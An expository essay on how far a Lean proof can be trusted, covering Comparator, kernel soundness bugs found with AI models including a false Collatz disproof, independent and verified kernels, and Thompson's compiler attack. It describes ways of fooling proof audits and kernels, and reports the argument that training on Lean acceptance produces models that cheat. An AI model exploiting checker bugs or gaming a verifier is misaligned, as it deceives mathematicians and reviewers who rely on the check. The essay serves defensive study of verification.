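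A program in the source can also redefine the plus sign so that Lean accepts a theorem that reads 2 + 2 = 5. It can interfere with Lean's record of what has been proved, too. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed that a short program could add a "theorem" to that record without sending it to the kernel, and Lean then treated it as already checked. The "theorem" was the proposition False, yet its axiom list was empty.

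In the LCF design, the programming language prevents this by letting only the kernel create theorems. Lean 4 lacks this protection because its record is ordinary data that a user's program can build. Carneiro argued in the same discussion that people should think of proof assistants as "proof compilers" that turn source code into a low-level proof, and that a small separate program should decide whether that proof is valid. He also thought it extremely risky to let a large untrusted program and a small trusted one share memory.

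The first remedy was lean4checker, which Morrison had working as a prototype within a day. It reruns the kernel on every definition and proof in a build's compiled files, so it catches theorems that skipped the kernel. But it can't check whether a theorem is the one the user wanted. It also relies on the compiled files being well formed. Lean loads these files straight into memory and follows the addresses they contain, so a carefully corrupted file could take over the checker. Hanson (2026) considers lean4checker useful only against basic tampering.

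An audit can accept an invalid proof even when the kernel works correctly. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), on AI-written proofs about control systems, describes an audit that read the axiom report from the build log. The code under test could also write to that log, and in a trial attack the audit accepted a proof of False. The repaired version uses a separate program to collect the axioms, and a test inserts a false axiom to confirm that the audit rejects it. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for AI-written proofs in Rocq, runs its audit in a separate process for a similar reason.

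### How Comparator separates the statement from the proof

Comparator is a tool from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. It works with two files. The person who wants the theorem writes the challenge, which contains the statement and a `sorry`. The solution comes from whoever claims to have a proof. Henrik Böving, who wrote the tool, posted a tiny example in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), and it happens to be the statement from the proof checked by hand earlier. The challenge is:

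```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry
```

The solution repeats the statement and supplies a proof:

```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

Comparator trusts the challenge completely and assumes that the solution may be, in Böving's words, "arbitrarily evil". As he explains in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), and as Reservoir's *Comparator* sets out in more detail, the tool works like this:

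1. It builds each file in a sandbox.
2. A separate process, also in a sandbox, exports each result as plain text. If a damaged file takes over this process, all the process can do is send bad text.
3. It compares the two statements, and every definition they depend on, symbol by symbol. If the solution had changed the meaning of the arrow, the comparison would fail.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a list chosen by the user.
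5. It sends the whole exported solution through the kernel from the beginning.

In October 2025, the logic for comparing statements and axioms was only 176 lines of code. Checking a new proof about an Erdős problem, along with the library results it relies on, took about 20 seconds on one processor core.

This division leaves the reader much less to check. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) concerns a famous theorem about when Fourier series converge. Its definitions and main statements fit in one 170-line file, less than a hundredth of the project, and Comparator confirms that the project proves exactly those statements. The number theorist's challenge could be even shorter because Mathlib already defines the Riemann hypothesis. She only needs to import the library and write one line.

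The challenge has to fix everything that matters, though. Suppose the solver must define a proposition X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if X is. The intended X is "true" or "false", but a solver can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this proof even though it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true, so someone has to inspect any definition the solver supplies.

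In *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, Comparator's verdicts nearly match those of SafeVerify, an independent tool that also compares a solution with a reference statement. The paper reports that SafeVerify accepted proofs by Claude Opus 4.8 for 147 of 492 conjectures, while Comparator accepted 144. Comparator rejected five of the 147, whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

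A pass from Comparator still depends on the kernel and the sandbox. The Lean Language Reference notes that some recently repaired kernel bugs could get past Comparator unless an independent kernel also checked the proof. Comparator's documentation tells users to run it with an extra restriction because its sandboxing tool has a weakness that only a later version of Linux will remove. Nobody could discover that weakness by reasoning about the theorem, so trust in the sandbox is empirical.

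The number theorist can avoid this premise, because she needs the sandbox only if she runs the author's source code. If someone else builds the project and sends her the exported text, she can compare its statement with her own and give the proof to a kernel without running anything the author wrote. She doesn't have to trust the person who built it either. If the build went wrong or somebody tampered with it, she has a different text, which the kernel must still accept as a proof of her statement. Checking the exported text therefore doesn't require trusting whoever produced it, as running the source would.

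### What the Lean community asked for in 2025

In September 2025 Rute wrote that people commonly asked whether a large AI-generated proof compiles, whether it uses only the three standard axioms, and whether lean4checker accepts it. He objected that these questions leave out the meaning of the statement and many ways of exploiting Lean. He proposed extracting the main theorem and its definitions into a template without proofs, having a person read it, running lean4checker on the full project, and then comparing the project with the template using a tool such as SafeVerify.

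By December he was asking the community for more. He wrote that it had no clear notion of correctness for a proof whose author might be a crank or an AI system. He wanted good documentation, a Comparator that had been tested hard before anyone needed it, and agreed statement files for open problems. Agreed files help because a statement that existed before the proof can't have been adjusted to fit it. But they take work to prepare. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, for example, relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Mathlib.

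The Lean community already had a guide, *Did you prove it?*, which covers whether the code is in a proper project, whether the project compiles, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, whether the proof uses only the standard axioms, and whether it proves what its author claims. It is easy to overlook whether the build includes the main theorem's file, and a project can compile without errors because Lean never checked that file.

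The mathematician Timothy Chow wanted people to say whom they were defending against. A government promoting a weak code, an AI model that is good at finding subtle bugs, and a person who won't admit a mistake are different opponents, and no check can be expected to stop all of them. He also thought well-known conjectures were the easier case. A referee may struggle to tell whether the Lean version of an ordinary lemma from a preprint matches the original, even if the author cooperates.

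Few people used the strict tools at that time. Boris Alexeev, who had worked on several Erdős problems with AI, checked his proofs by hand or with a script he called easily exploitable. Comparator's instructions are not to compile the solution beforehand, because doing so could alter the challenge. Rute thought such an attack was beyond the AI systems of the day. Lean's official advice is now more cautious. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious.

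Faster, weaker checks remain in use because AI developers must test huge numbers of proofs. *AXLE* (2026) describes a service that checks the axioms but assumes that every theorem in Lean's record went through the kernel, an assumption that fails in Limperg's example. Böving resisted a proposed fast mode for Comparator because he wanted a pass to have only one meaning, and Voss asked that any faster version at least have a different name. If the number theorist hears only that "Lean accepted the proof", she should ask which of these checks it passed and who wrote the statement file.

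## Kernel bugs and independent kernels

When Comparator passes a proof, the number theorist knows that Lean's kernel accepted a proof of the right statement from the right axioms. She still depends on the kernel having no soundness bug. According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version. In 2026 people began using AI models to look for such bugs, and they found many.

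The model searches for a proof of False that the checker accepts, and running the checker shows whether it has succeeded. In March 2026 Stérin set Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on several systems. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda (a separate kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust), one in lean4lean, and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts helped more with some systems than with others, so these counts don't rank the systems by safety.

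A count of zero may also mean that the search missed a bug. Lean 4.28.0 already contained a kernel bug that the developers fixed only in August, after version 4.33.0. New versions of Lean come out about once a month, so the bug was probably present during the search.

### Two bugs in July

On 22 July Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the official kernel. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the proof checked by hand earlier, the function rule used up every assumption, so no variable was left over. A leftover variable would stand for an unproved assumption. The kernel rejected leftover variables in ordinary definitions and theorems but missed them in opaque definitions, whose contents Lean never unfolds. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process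 as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved it or found an exception. Kumar's files contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted them.

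On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a short proof of False and reported it. Anything can be proved from False, so the kernel's acceptance of the disproof was no evidence against the conjecture. According to de Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed and improved it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

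### The check that was missing

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are types that appear inside another type in their own definition. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller trees, one for each child, so the type "tree" appears inside the type "list". The kernel handles this by building an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of "list" that holds only trees, and working with the copy.

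Some types have a phantom parameter, which is a parameter that their elements never use. When the kernel copied such a type, it left out the phantom parameter and the expression supplied for it, so it never checked that expression. An author could therefore derive False by supplying an expression that broke the typing rules.

Nobody could have written this definition in ordinary Lean source, because Lean checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's development avoided this check by using a program to send the definition directly to the kernel. Comparator did not protect against this, because the export to plain text preserved the definition and Comparator then passed it to the same faulty kernel. De Moura classed the bug as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's rules.

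nanoda did check the expression in the phantom position, so it should have rejected the proof. But the week-old version had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracts a component from a structure, it names the type of that structure, and nanoda did not verify the name. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix was about a week old when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The expression in Kumar's proof was one that the official kernel never looked at and that the old nanoda looked at and wrongly accepted. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

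It isn't clear why the two bugs came to light in the same weeks. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become good enough to find both bugs. The third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code.

### How people saw that the disproof was false

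Two kernels had accepted the proof, but it did not mislead people for long. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a wager between Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods, Max writes that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat. He says Kumar had found the bug and used it "cheekily" to promote his company, whose product relies on a verified checker.

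Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative, describes two signs that something was wrong. Lean reports an error before the kernel sees the faulty definition if someone rewrites it as ordinary source code, and trying to inspect the definition in Lean's editor also causes an error. Both errors come from software outside the kernel, which nobody normally has to trust. These errors are a reason to look more closely, although the software that produces them can't certify a proof.

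The two men bet $256 on whether this will keep working. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof, perhaps of a significant result, that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers. The flaw may be a bug or a subtly wrong statement. Both men expect AI systems to find and exploit more soundness bugs, but they disagree about whether people will notice.

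Max argues that companies train models on Lean proofs and reward them when Lean accepts the result, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas answers that a cheat has to do something unusual somewhere, and that Lean offers many ways to look for it. A proof exported as plain text can't run any code, so people can examine it as long as they like. Thomas worries most about small exploits in very large proofs. His argument is more convincing for Kumar's file, which people had strong reasons to doubt, than for a result that everybody expects to be true, because reviewers search much harder when the conclusion surprises them.

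### More fixes in August

After the Collatz case, the developers searched the kernel for similar problems. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past Comparator. Another arose because the kernel gives its auxiliary types names containing `_nested`, and an author could cause a clash by using such a name for something else.

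Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with fixes for two bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported the first, which the company's internal models had found. It involved the kernel's incomplete test for definitional equality, which can match A with B and B with C but not A with C. To save time, the kernel grouped all expressions it had found equal, so after matching A with B and B with C, it would also match A with C. The result therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made.

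The right answer in theory was "yes". A failed comparison usually just blocks a proof, but the kernel also used the test when generating an inductive type's induction principle and computation rule, which it does in separate passes. In an example from the Lean Kernel Arena, the two passes got different answers, so the induction principle required an induction hypothesis that the computation rule left out. The exploit used this mismatch to construct a proposition with two distinguishable proofs. This contradicts Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal.

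The second bug involved the same treatment of proofs. Suppose one proof that some number is odd uses 3 and another uses 5. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so extracting the number from each would make 3 equal 5. To prevent this, the kernel has to recognize when a type is a proposition and forbid the extraction. In some cases it could not determine whether a type was a proposition, and it treated the type as a non-proposition instead of reporting an error. According to Lean's notes, nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False, while the developers believed that lean4lean did not have the bug. The first fix missed a second copy of the faulty code elsewhere in the kernel.

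Other problems in the same release were in code beneath the kernel, so someone could read every line of the kernel and miss them. Lean counts how many places use each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could push this counter past its limit, corrupt the memory and then prove False. Some official releases also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, that gave wrong results in rare cases.

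### How much a second kernel adds

A second kernel helps only if it rejects false proofs that the first one accepts. Suppose that each of two kernels accepts a given false proof with probability 1/1,000. (The numbers are invented.) If their failures are independent, the probability that both accept it is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the false proofs that get past the first kernel also get past the second. The probability becomes

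1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

which is a hundred times higher. The second kernel still makes an undetected error ten times less likely, but most of the apparent benefit has gone. How often the second kernel fails overall matters less than how often it fails on the proofs that the first kernel has wrongly accepted.

The bugs of that summer give a rough idea of this. Lean's release notes record how nanoda handled four soundness problems in the official system. It did not share the Collatz bug, rejected both exploits based on the inconsistent comparisons, and was unaffected by the memory problem because it doesn't use Lean's runtime software. However, it accepted the proof that misused propositions. One failure in four would raise the probability in the example to 1 in 4,000. Four cases are far too few for an estimate, and attackers constructed some of these proofs deliberately, but they show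 that two kernels by different authors can fail on the same proof.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on a few inputs. The programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

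People who write kernels for Lean have more in common than those students did. Some translate existing code. The Lean Kernel Arena describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Kernel writers also lack a complete mathematical specification. Thomas complains that Lean's type theory is partly defined by what the kernel accepts, so a programmer who is unsure about a rule may have to check what the official kernel does. If the official kernel is wrong about that rule, the new one may well be wrong too.

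The number theorist therefore can't treat a second kernel's acceptance of a proof as independent evidence just because someone else wrote the kernel. The acceptance is stronger evidence if that programmer worked from the published rules, used a different language and avoided the first kernel's libraries. She learns all of this from experience, so the second kernel gives her better empirical evidence but doesn't remove the need for it.

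### Why combining two bugs defeats the arithmetic

The calculation above multiplies two small probabilities, which assumes that the false proof arose without regard to either kernel's bugs, as an honest mistake would. An attacker chooses the proof to exploit those bugs. If she knows one in each kernel and can use both in the same file, both kernels will accept it every time, even if the bugs are unrelated and an accidental error would almost never trigger both. Adding a second kernel means that she has to find one more bug.

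She also has to make the bugs work together, which is usually harder. Suppose she uses the official kernel's bug in one line of a proof and nanoda's in another. The official kernel may reject the second line, and nanoda the first. Both programs have to accept every line. The Collatz bug made this easy because it created a place the official kernel never checked, where she could put anything that nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean's release notes state that the bug allowed such combinations, and they recommend that anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs also keep nanoda up to date.

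De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people must use current versions of both programs. This is right, though updating only protects against bugs that somebody has reported, and an attacker with a strong model may know of others.

People can keep checking a stored proof for years after it is published, using repaired kernels and kernels that did not exist when the attacker wrote it. This gives the defender an advantage, because the attacker can't tailor a proof to the bugs of a kernel that nobody has written yet. Her proof may still exploit such a bug by luck, particularly if the new kernel's author makes a common mistake. So if the number theorist suspects an attack, acceptance by a kernel written after the proof is better evidence than acceptance by one the attacker could have tested it on.

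### What the Lean Kernel Arena measures

The Lean Kernel Arena collects these lessons in a public set of test files. In late November 2026 it had 97 files that a kernel should reject and 150 that it should accept. Many of the invalid files test a single rule, such as the ban on defining a type like Bad. Others come from real soundness bugs, so developers can check whether a new kernel repeats them. In a January discussion with Hanson, Breitner explained that the Arena gives checkers only exported proofs. It therefore doesn't cover attacks on the sandbox or on Lean's source language.

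The current official kernel, version 4.35.0, gets every one of these files right, according to its Lean Kernel Arena page. nanoda rejects all 97 invalid files, accepts 148 of the 150 valid ones and declines the other two. Of the 36 entries, 15 reject every invalid file. Another 12 accept no invalid files but decline, crash or run out of time on some. The remaining nine accept at least one invalid file.

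Those nine entries make 29 mistakes, which overlap as Knight and Leveson's experiment would suggest. The mistakes fall on only 14 of the 97 files, and six entries wrongly accept the same file. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, six on a single file would be extremely unlikely. Related entries explain part of the overlap. Judging by their names, four of the six form two pairs, metalean-slow with metalean-fast and nanoclo with nanoclo-fortran. Counting each pair as one program still leaves four separate programs with the same fault.

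The figure of 36 therefore overstates how many independent checks the number theorist could get. Two other entries, kefir and kefir-wasm, come from the same version of the same source code. The Lean Kernel Arena describes another, kiota, as written from scratch and "not a nanoda fork", which suggests that forks are not rare. kiota accepts no invalid file, though it declines two.

Kernels also disagree about valid proofs. One test is a 1.5-gigabyte proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. The official kernel checks it in about 11 minutes, and 27 of the 36 entries accept it. Eight fail to finish or decline, and lean4lean rejects it. The Arena counts this as lean4lean's mistake, one of seven it makes on valid files. So a single rejection doesn't show that a proof is wrong. The number theorist can infer from the disagreement that at least one program has a fault or a limitation, but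 somebody then has to find the line where the programs disagree and work out which is right. That last step takes ordinary reasoning about a small piece of text, and it can settle the matter without relying on anyone's track record.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can download most of the tests and adjust a kernel until it passes them. It shows that the kernel no longer has the known bugs, but the kernel may still have others, as the official kernel did on the morning of 25 July, when it had no known soundness bugs.

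### More kernels or a smaller one

De Moura thinks open attacks make Lean stronger. People publish their exploits, the developers repair the kernel within hours or days, and each exploit can become a test for every other kernel. According to slides that Lean published in June, before the Collatz case, disagreement between two independent kernels reveals bugs that neither would catch alone. After the case, the developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. They also changed the kernel to check the induction principles it generates instead of assuming they are correct.

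Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the same events in a post on the blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that someone might find a monstrous new one tomorrow, but he objects to Lean's design. In Isabelle and HOL Light, inductive types are not part of the basic logic. When a user defines one, a program outside the kernel constructs it from simpler notions and proves its principle of induction through the kernel. If that program has a bug, the construction fails and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the corresponding code is inside the kernel, where a bug can produce a proof of False.

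The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Paulson's diagnosis. Carneiro had already blamed the end of Lean's spotless record on features that Lean 4 added to the kernel, naming large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in component extraction. All three caused trouble that summer: the GMP library, the Collatz bug, and the proof that extracted data from a proposition. Comparing Lean 4 with Lean 3 is not quite fair, since nobody had models like GPT-5.6 Sol to search the older kernel for bugs, but the new bugs were concentrated in the parts that a smaller kernel would leave out.

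Lean's design has advantages. Its kernel can carry out large computations itself, and Lean stores the proofs that de Moura's second kernels need, which LCF-style systems usually don't keep. But a system can store its proofs and still have a small kernel. Breitner's lean-inductive-models (ind-models in the Arena) is a partial step towards this, because it translates Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions and checks those. It rejected both exploits based on inconsistent comparisons, and it accepts none of the Arena's invalid files.

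More kernels give the number theorist more evidence that a proof is correct, but this evidence consists of facts about programs and their authors, such as who copied from whom and which bugs people have fixed. A smaller kernel gives her less to read, so she can more easily rely on her own reasoning instead of such facts. Lean's official kernel is too large for most people to do that, so until someone shrinks it or proves it correct, most of its users will rely on its history.

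## Proving the checker correct, and trusting the machine it runs on

A proof that a kernel is correct would cover the bugs nobody has found as well as the known ones in its record, and it would give the number theorist an argument about the program itself. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1990s, and in October 2026 Lean's developers began shipping two checkers with proofs of this kind.

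### The form of the theorem

Let C be a checker. The theorem about it looks like this:

For every proof P and statement S, if C accepts P as a proof of S, then the rules of the logic allow a derivation of S.

This excludes programming errors. A second theorem is that everything the rules derive is true in some model, such as the translation of Lean's types into sets. Together the two theorems imply that whatever C accepts is true in the model, so C never accepts a proof of False.

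The three rules from the proof checked by hand (assumption, application and function) are enough to show how people prove the first theorem. Suppose a program takes a term and works out its type. To prove that it returns only types the rules allow, we assume that it does so for all shorter terms and go through the rules one at a time. Given f a, the program works out that f has a type of the form A → B, works out the type of a, compares that type with A, and returns B if they match. Because f and a are shorter than f a, we have assumed that the rules allow f : A → B and a : A, so the application rule gives f a : B. The other two cases are about as short.

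Suppose the programmer forgot the comparison. The program still returns B, but we know only that a has some type D, and no rule leads from f : A → B and a : D to f a : B. The proof gets stuck where the program lacks the check. The Collatz bug was also a missing check, and anyone trying to prove that kernel correct would have got stuck on it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker is useful. A program that rejects every proof satisfies it, so people still have to test whether a verified checker accepts valid proofs.

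### What Gödel's theorem forbids

Ideally, a proof assistant would prove its own checker sound without assuming anything extra. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, rules this out. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If we number all possible proofs, "T is consistent" becomes a statement of arithmetic, namely that no number belongs to a proof of False. Call this statement Con(T). Gödel's theorem is:

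If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

Suppose T proved that a checker C for T's own proofs accepts only proofs of true statements. Then T would prove that C never accepts a proof of False. If T also proved that C accepts every correct proof in T, it would follow in T that no proof of False exists, which is Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T would then be inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T's proof that C is sound would give no reason to trust C.

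This also makes the prohibition less limiting than it might seem. A proof of Con(T) in T could not reassure someone who seriously doubts T, because an inconsistent T would also prove Con(T).

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, worked within the limit in two ways in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). He modelled the system's kernel inside HOL Light itself. He used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent if the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite type exists, is removed. He also proved that the full logic is consistent, using HOL Light with an extra axiom that provides an uncountable type so large that the power set of anything smaller is still smaller. Anyone who doubts HOL Light's logic has more reason to doubt it with this axiom added, so the second proof can't answer a doubt about the rules, though it can still reveal mistakes in the program.

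Harrison's model left out the part of the kernel that handles new definitions. It was also a handwritten description of the code, so the real code could contain a mistake that the model did not.

### Proofs that reach the machine code

Milawa, which Jared Davis presented in 2009, avoids Gödel's limit by proving less about itself. It starts with a simple checker for a logic of recursive functions. A user can replace this checker with one that accepts bigger steps, once the current checker has accepted a proof that everything the new one accepts also has a proof in the original system. Davis went through a series of checkers this way. These results only concern what the original rules allow, so they would hold even if those rules allowed a proof of False.

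Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, to prove that Milawa's rules are sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp, follows them. They combined this with a proof about the program that runs the Lisp code. Their final theorem states that Milawa prints only true theorems when run as x86 machine code, the instructions that many ordinary processors execute.

Candle does the same for HOL Light's logic. Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented it in 2022 as a clone of HOL Light built on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and CakeML's developers proved that the machine code behaves as the source requires unless it runs out of memory. Every theorem that Candle's machine code produces is therefore valid in higher-order logic, provided that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists, the operating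 system loads the program properly, and the processor behaves according to a formal description of its instructions. HOL4 also checked this proof, but its own kernel is not verified.

### Why Rocq and Lean are harder

Rocq and Lean have more complicated rules. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq's kernel. They wrote a checker in Rocq for most of Rocq's logic, leaving out modules and one kind of universe polymorphism, and proved it correct. Their project, now called MetaRocq, assumes that computing with well-typed terms always ends. This assumption implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove this assumption.

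The corresponding assumption would be false for Lean. Carneiro adapts an example by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel in which a well-typed Lean term computes forever. His checker, lean4lean, therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib.

Carneiro has defined Lean's typing rules in Lean, proved basic facts about them, and verified a few representative functions of lean4lean. This work exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. The full proof depends on conjectures that nobody has proved yet, including that a term has only one type and that equal function types have equal input types and equal output types. Carneiro also hasn't settled exactly which equations a valid inductive definition may add to the theory, which he calls the largest remaining theoretical gap.

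The error in his 2019 thesis shows why such facts are hard to prove. He had sorted typing derivations into levels so that he could reason about one level at a time. His proof required, for example, that substituting a term from level 3 into a derivation at level 4 give a result at level 4, the higher of the two. In fact the result can reach level 7, their sum, so the induction fails.

A finished proof would also be evidence about Lean's official kernel, because lean4lean follows it closely and shares its data structure for expressions. But they are separate programs in different languages, so the theorem would apply only to lean4lean.

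### con-leche and con-ron

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes looking for a faster route. His first idea was a checker that justifies each step as it takes it, which he calls "verifying" as opposed to "verified". He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it translated each Lean expression e into a set [e]. Whenever the program reduced e to e′, it also had to prove [e] = [e′], and whenever it found that e had type t, it had to prove [e] ∈ [t]. A small LCF-style kernel for set theory checked these proofs, so a bug in the rest of the program could at worst make the checker fail.

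The experiment handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical, partly because of expressions such as (λx : A. b) a, which reduce to b with a in place of x. Justifying this reduction in set theory requires showing that [a] belongs to the function's domain, which doesn't follow from the whole expression denoting a member of some set. In ordinary type theory, one would look at which typing rules could have produced the expression and rely on facts like Carneiro's conjecture about function types. Without those facts, the program had to recheck the types each time.

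Breitner abandoned the experiment and turned to a verified checker, con-leche. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The theorem states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, following Carneiro's translation. An environment is the whole collection of definitions, axioms and theorems in a file. An environment that contains a proof of False has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept it. For the same reason, con-leche must reject a file that declares False as an axiom.

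The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Because the proof is written in Lean and is about a checker for Lean, Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. In January 2025, Broekhoff listed eight stages of verifying Lean and put Lean at the fifth, a kernel written in Lean. The seventh was a soundness proof for the kernel.

Con-leche is a verified checker, yet in late November it needed about half as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, according to the Lean Kernel Arena. It accepted none of the 97 invalid files there. It accepted 144 of the 150 valid ones and declined the other six, so it doesn't avoid accepting invalid files simply by rejecting everything.

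The theorem would have ruled out most of the kernel bugs of that summer, which were mistakes in the kernel's own code. It would not have ruled out the overflowing memory counter or the faulty arithmetic library, because these lie beneath the source code the proof covers. Because con-leche is written in Lean and relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, it could have similar problems.

Breitner made a second checker to deal with this. He used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the result, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that a remaining soundness bug in con-leche would most likely come from Lean's compiler or runtime, and that Rust's are very unlikely to have the same bug. This is plausible for the runtime and the arithmetic library but a little optimistic for the compilers,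 because both toolchains normally use LLVM, a shared set of compiler components, to generate the final machine code.

Lean now has a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that checks a project with the official kernel and four others, including these two. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. De Moura warns that checking with external kernels doesn't yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The proofs also need upkeep, because the developers are simplifying Lean's rules, and whenever they change a rule, Breitner has to change con-leche and repair its proof.

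### Who checks the proof about the checker

The official Lean kernel, whose bugs had prompted the work, checked con-leche's correctness proof. This looks circular, because if the kernel wrongly accepted the proof, con-leche might be unsound. Running con-leche on its own correctness proof would not rule this out, since an unsound checker might accept a faulty proof of its own soundness.

Con-leche still helps, because the number theorist has to trust the official kernel on only one proof, instead of on each new proof, every one of which gives an attacker a new opportunity. That one proof stays the same between revisions, and anybody can recheck it with other kernels. The Arena includes a 669-megabyte file exported from the con-leche project, and 27 of its 36 entries accept it. The Lean developers have also published the idea of the proof in ordinary prose, so a logician can judge whether the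 method should work.

But she has not read the formal proof, so when she uses it she relies on a machine's check of a long text, just as she does for the theorem she wanted to use. To replace that check with her own reasoning, she would have to work through an argument about con-leche's code herself. Hardly anyone will do that, although a determined reader could do it for HOL Light's kernel, which is about 400 lines long.

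### A compiler that hides its own changes

Suppose she does it anyway and is satisfied that the source code accepts only valid proofs. The computer doesn't run the source code. It runs machine code that a compiler produced, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how this gap could hide an attack. He described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. Change a compiler so that when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
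2. Change it again so that when it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both changes.
3. Compile this altered source code once, keep the resulting compiler, and restore the original source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler now shows nothing wrong. Yet every new compiler built with the altered one inherits both changes and compiles login programs that accept the secret password. A similar compiler could recognize a proof checker and make it accept any file that contains a certain name. Lean is in the situation Thompson described, because much of it is written in Lean and its developers use an earlier version to build each new one.

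In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a defence called diverse double-compiling. Suppose we have a compiler A, its source code s, and an unrelated compiler T. We first check that A reproduces itself byte for byte when it compiles s. Next we compile s with T to get a compiler X. X and A contain different machine code because different compilers produced them, but they behave alike if A is a faithful translation of s. We then compile s with X to get Y. If A is faithful to s, Y must be identical to A. If A contains hidden code that is not in s, X and Y will lack it, and Y will differ from A.

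The method fails if T contains the same trick, and ruling this out requires historical evidence about who wrote T and when. The method also establishes only that A matches its source, so ordinary bugs in that source remain.

CakeML's developers closed the gap differently, by running their compiler inside HOL4 as a series of logical deductions. This gave them a theorem about exactly which bytes the compiler produces from its own source code, so no other compiler had to translate that code. Thompson's attack is still possible, but it would have to target HOL4, which checked the proof, or the software that runs HOL4.

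### Processors that miscalculate

A processor can also execute correct machine code incorrectly. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up reciprocals of twin primes when he found that Intel's new Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly. When it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The fault was in the design, so another Pentium with the same design gave the same wrong answer.

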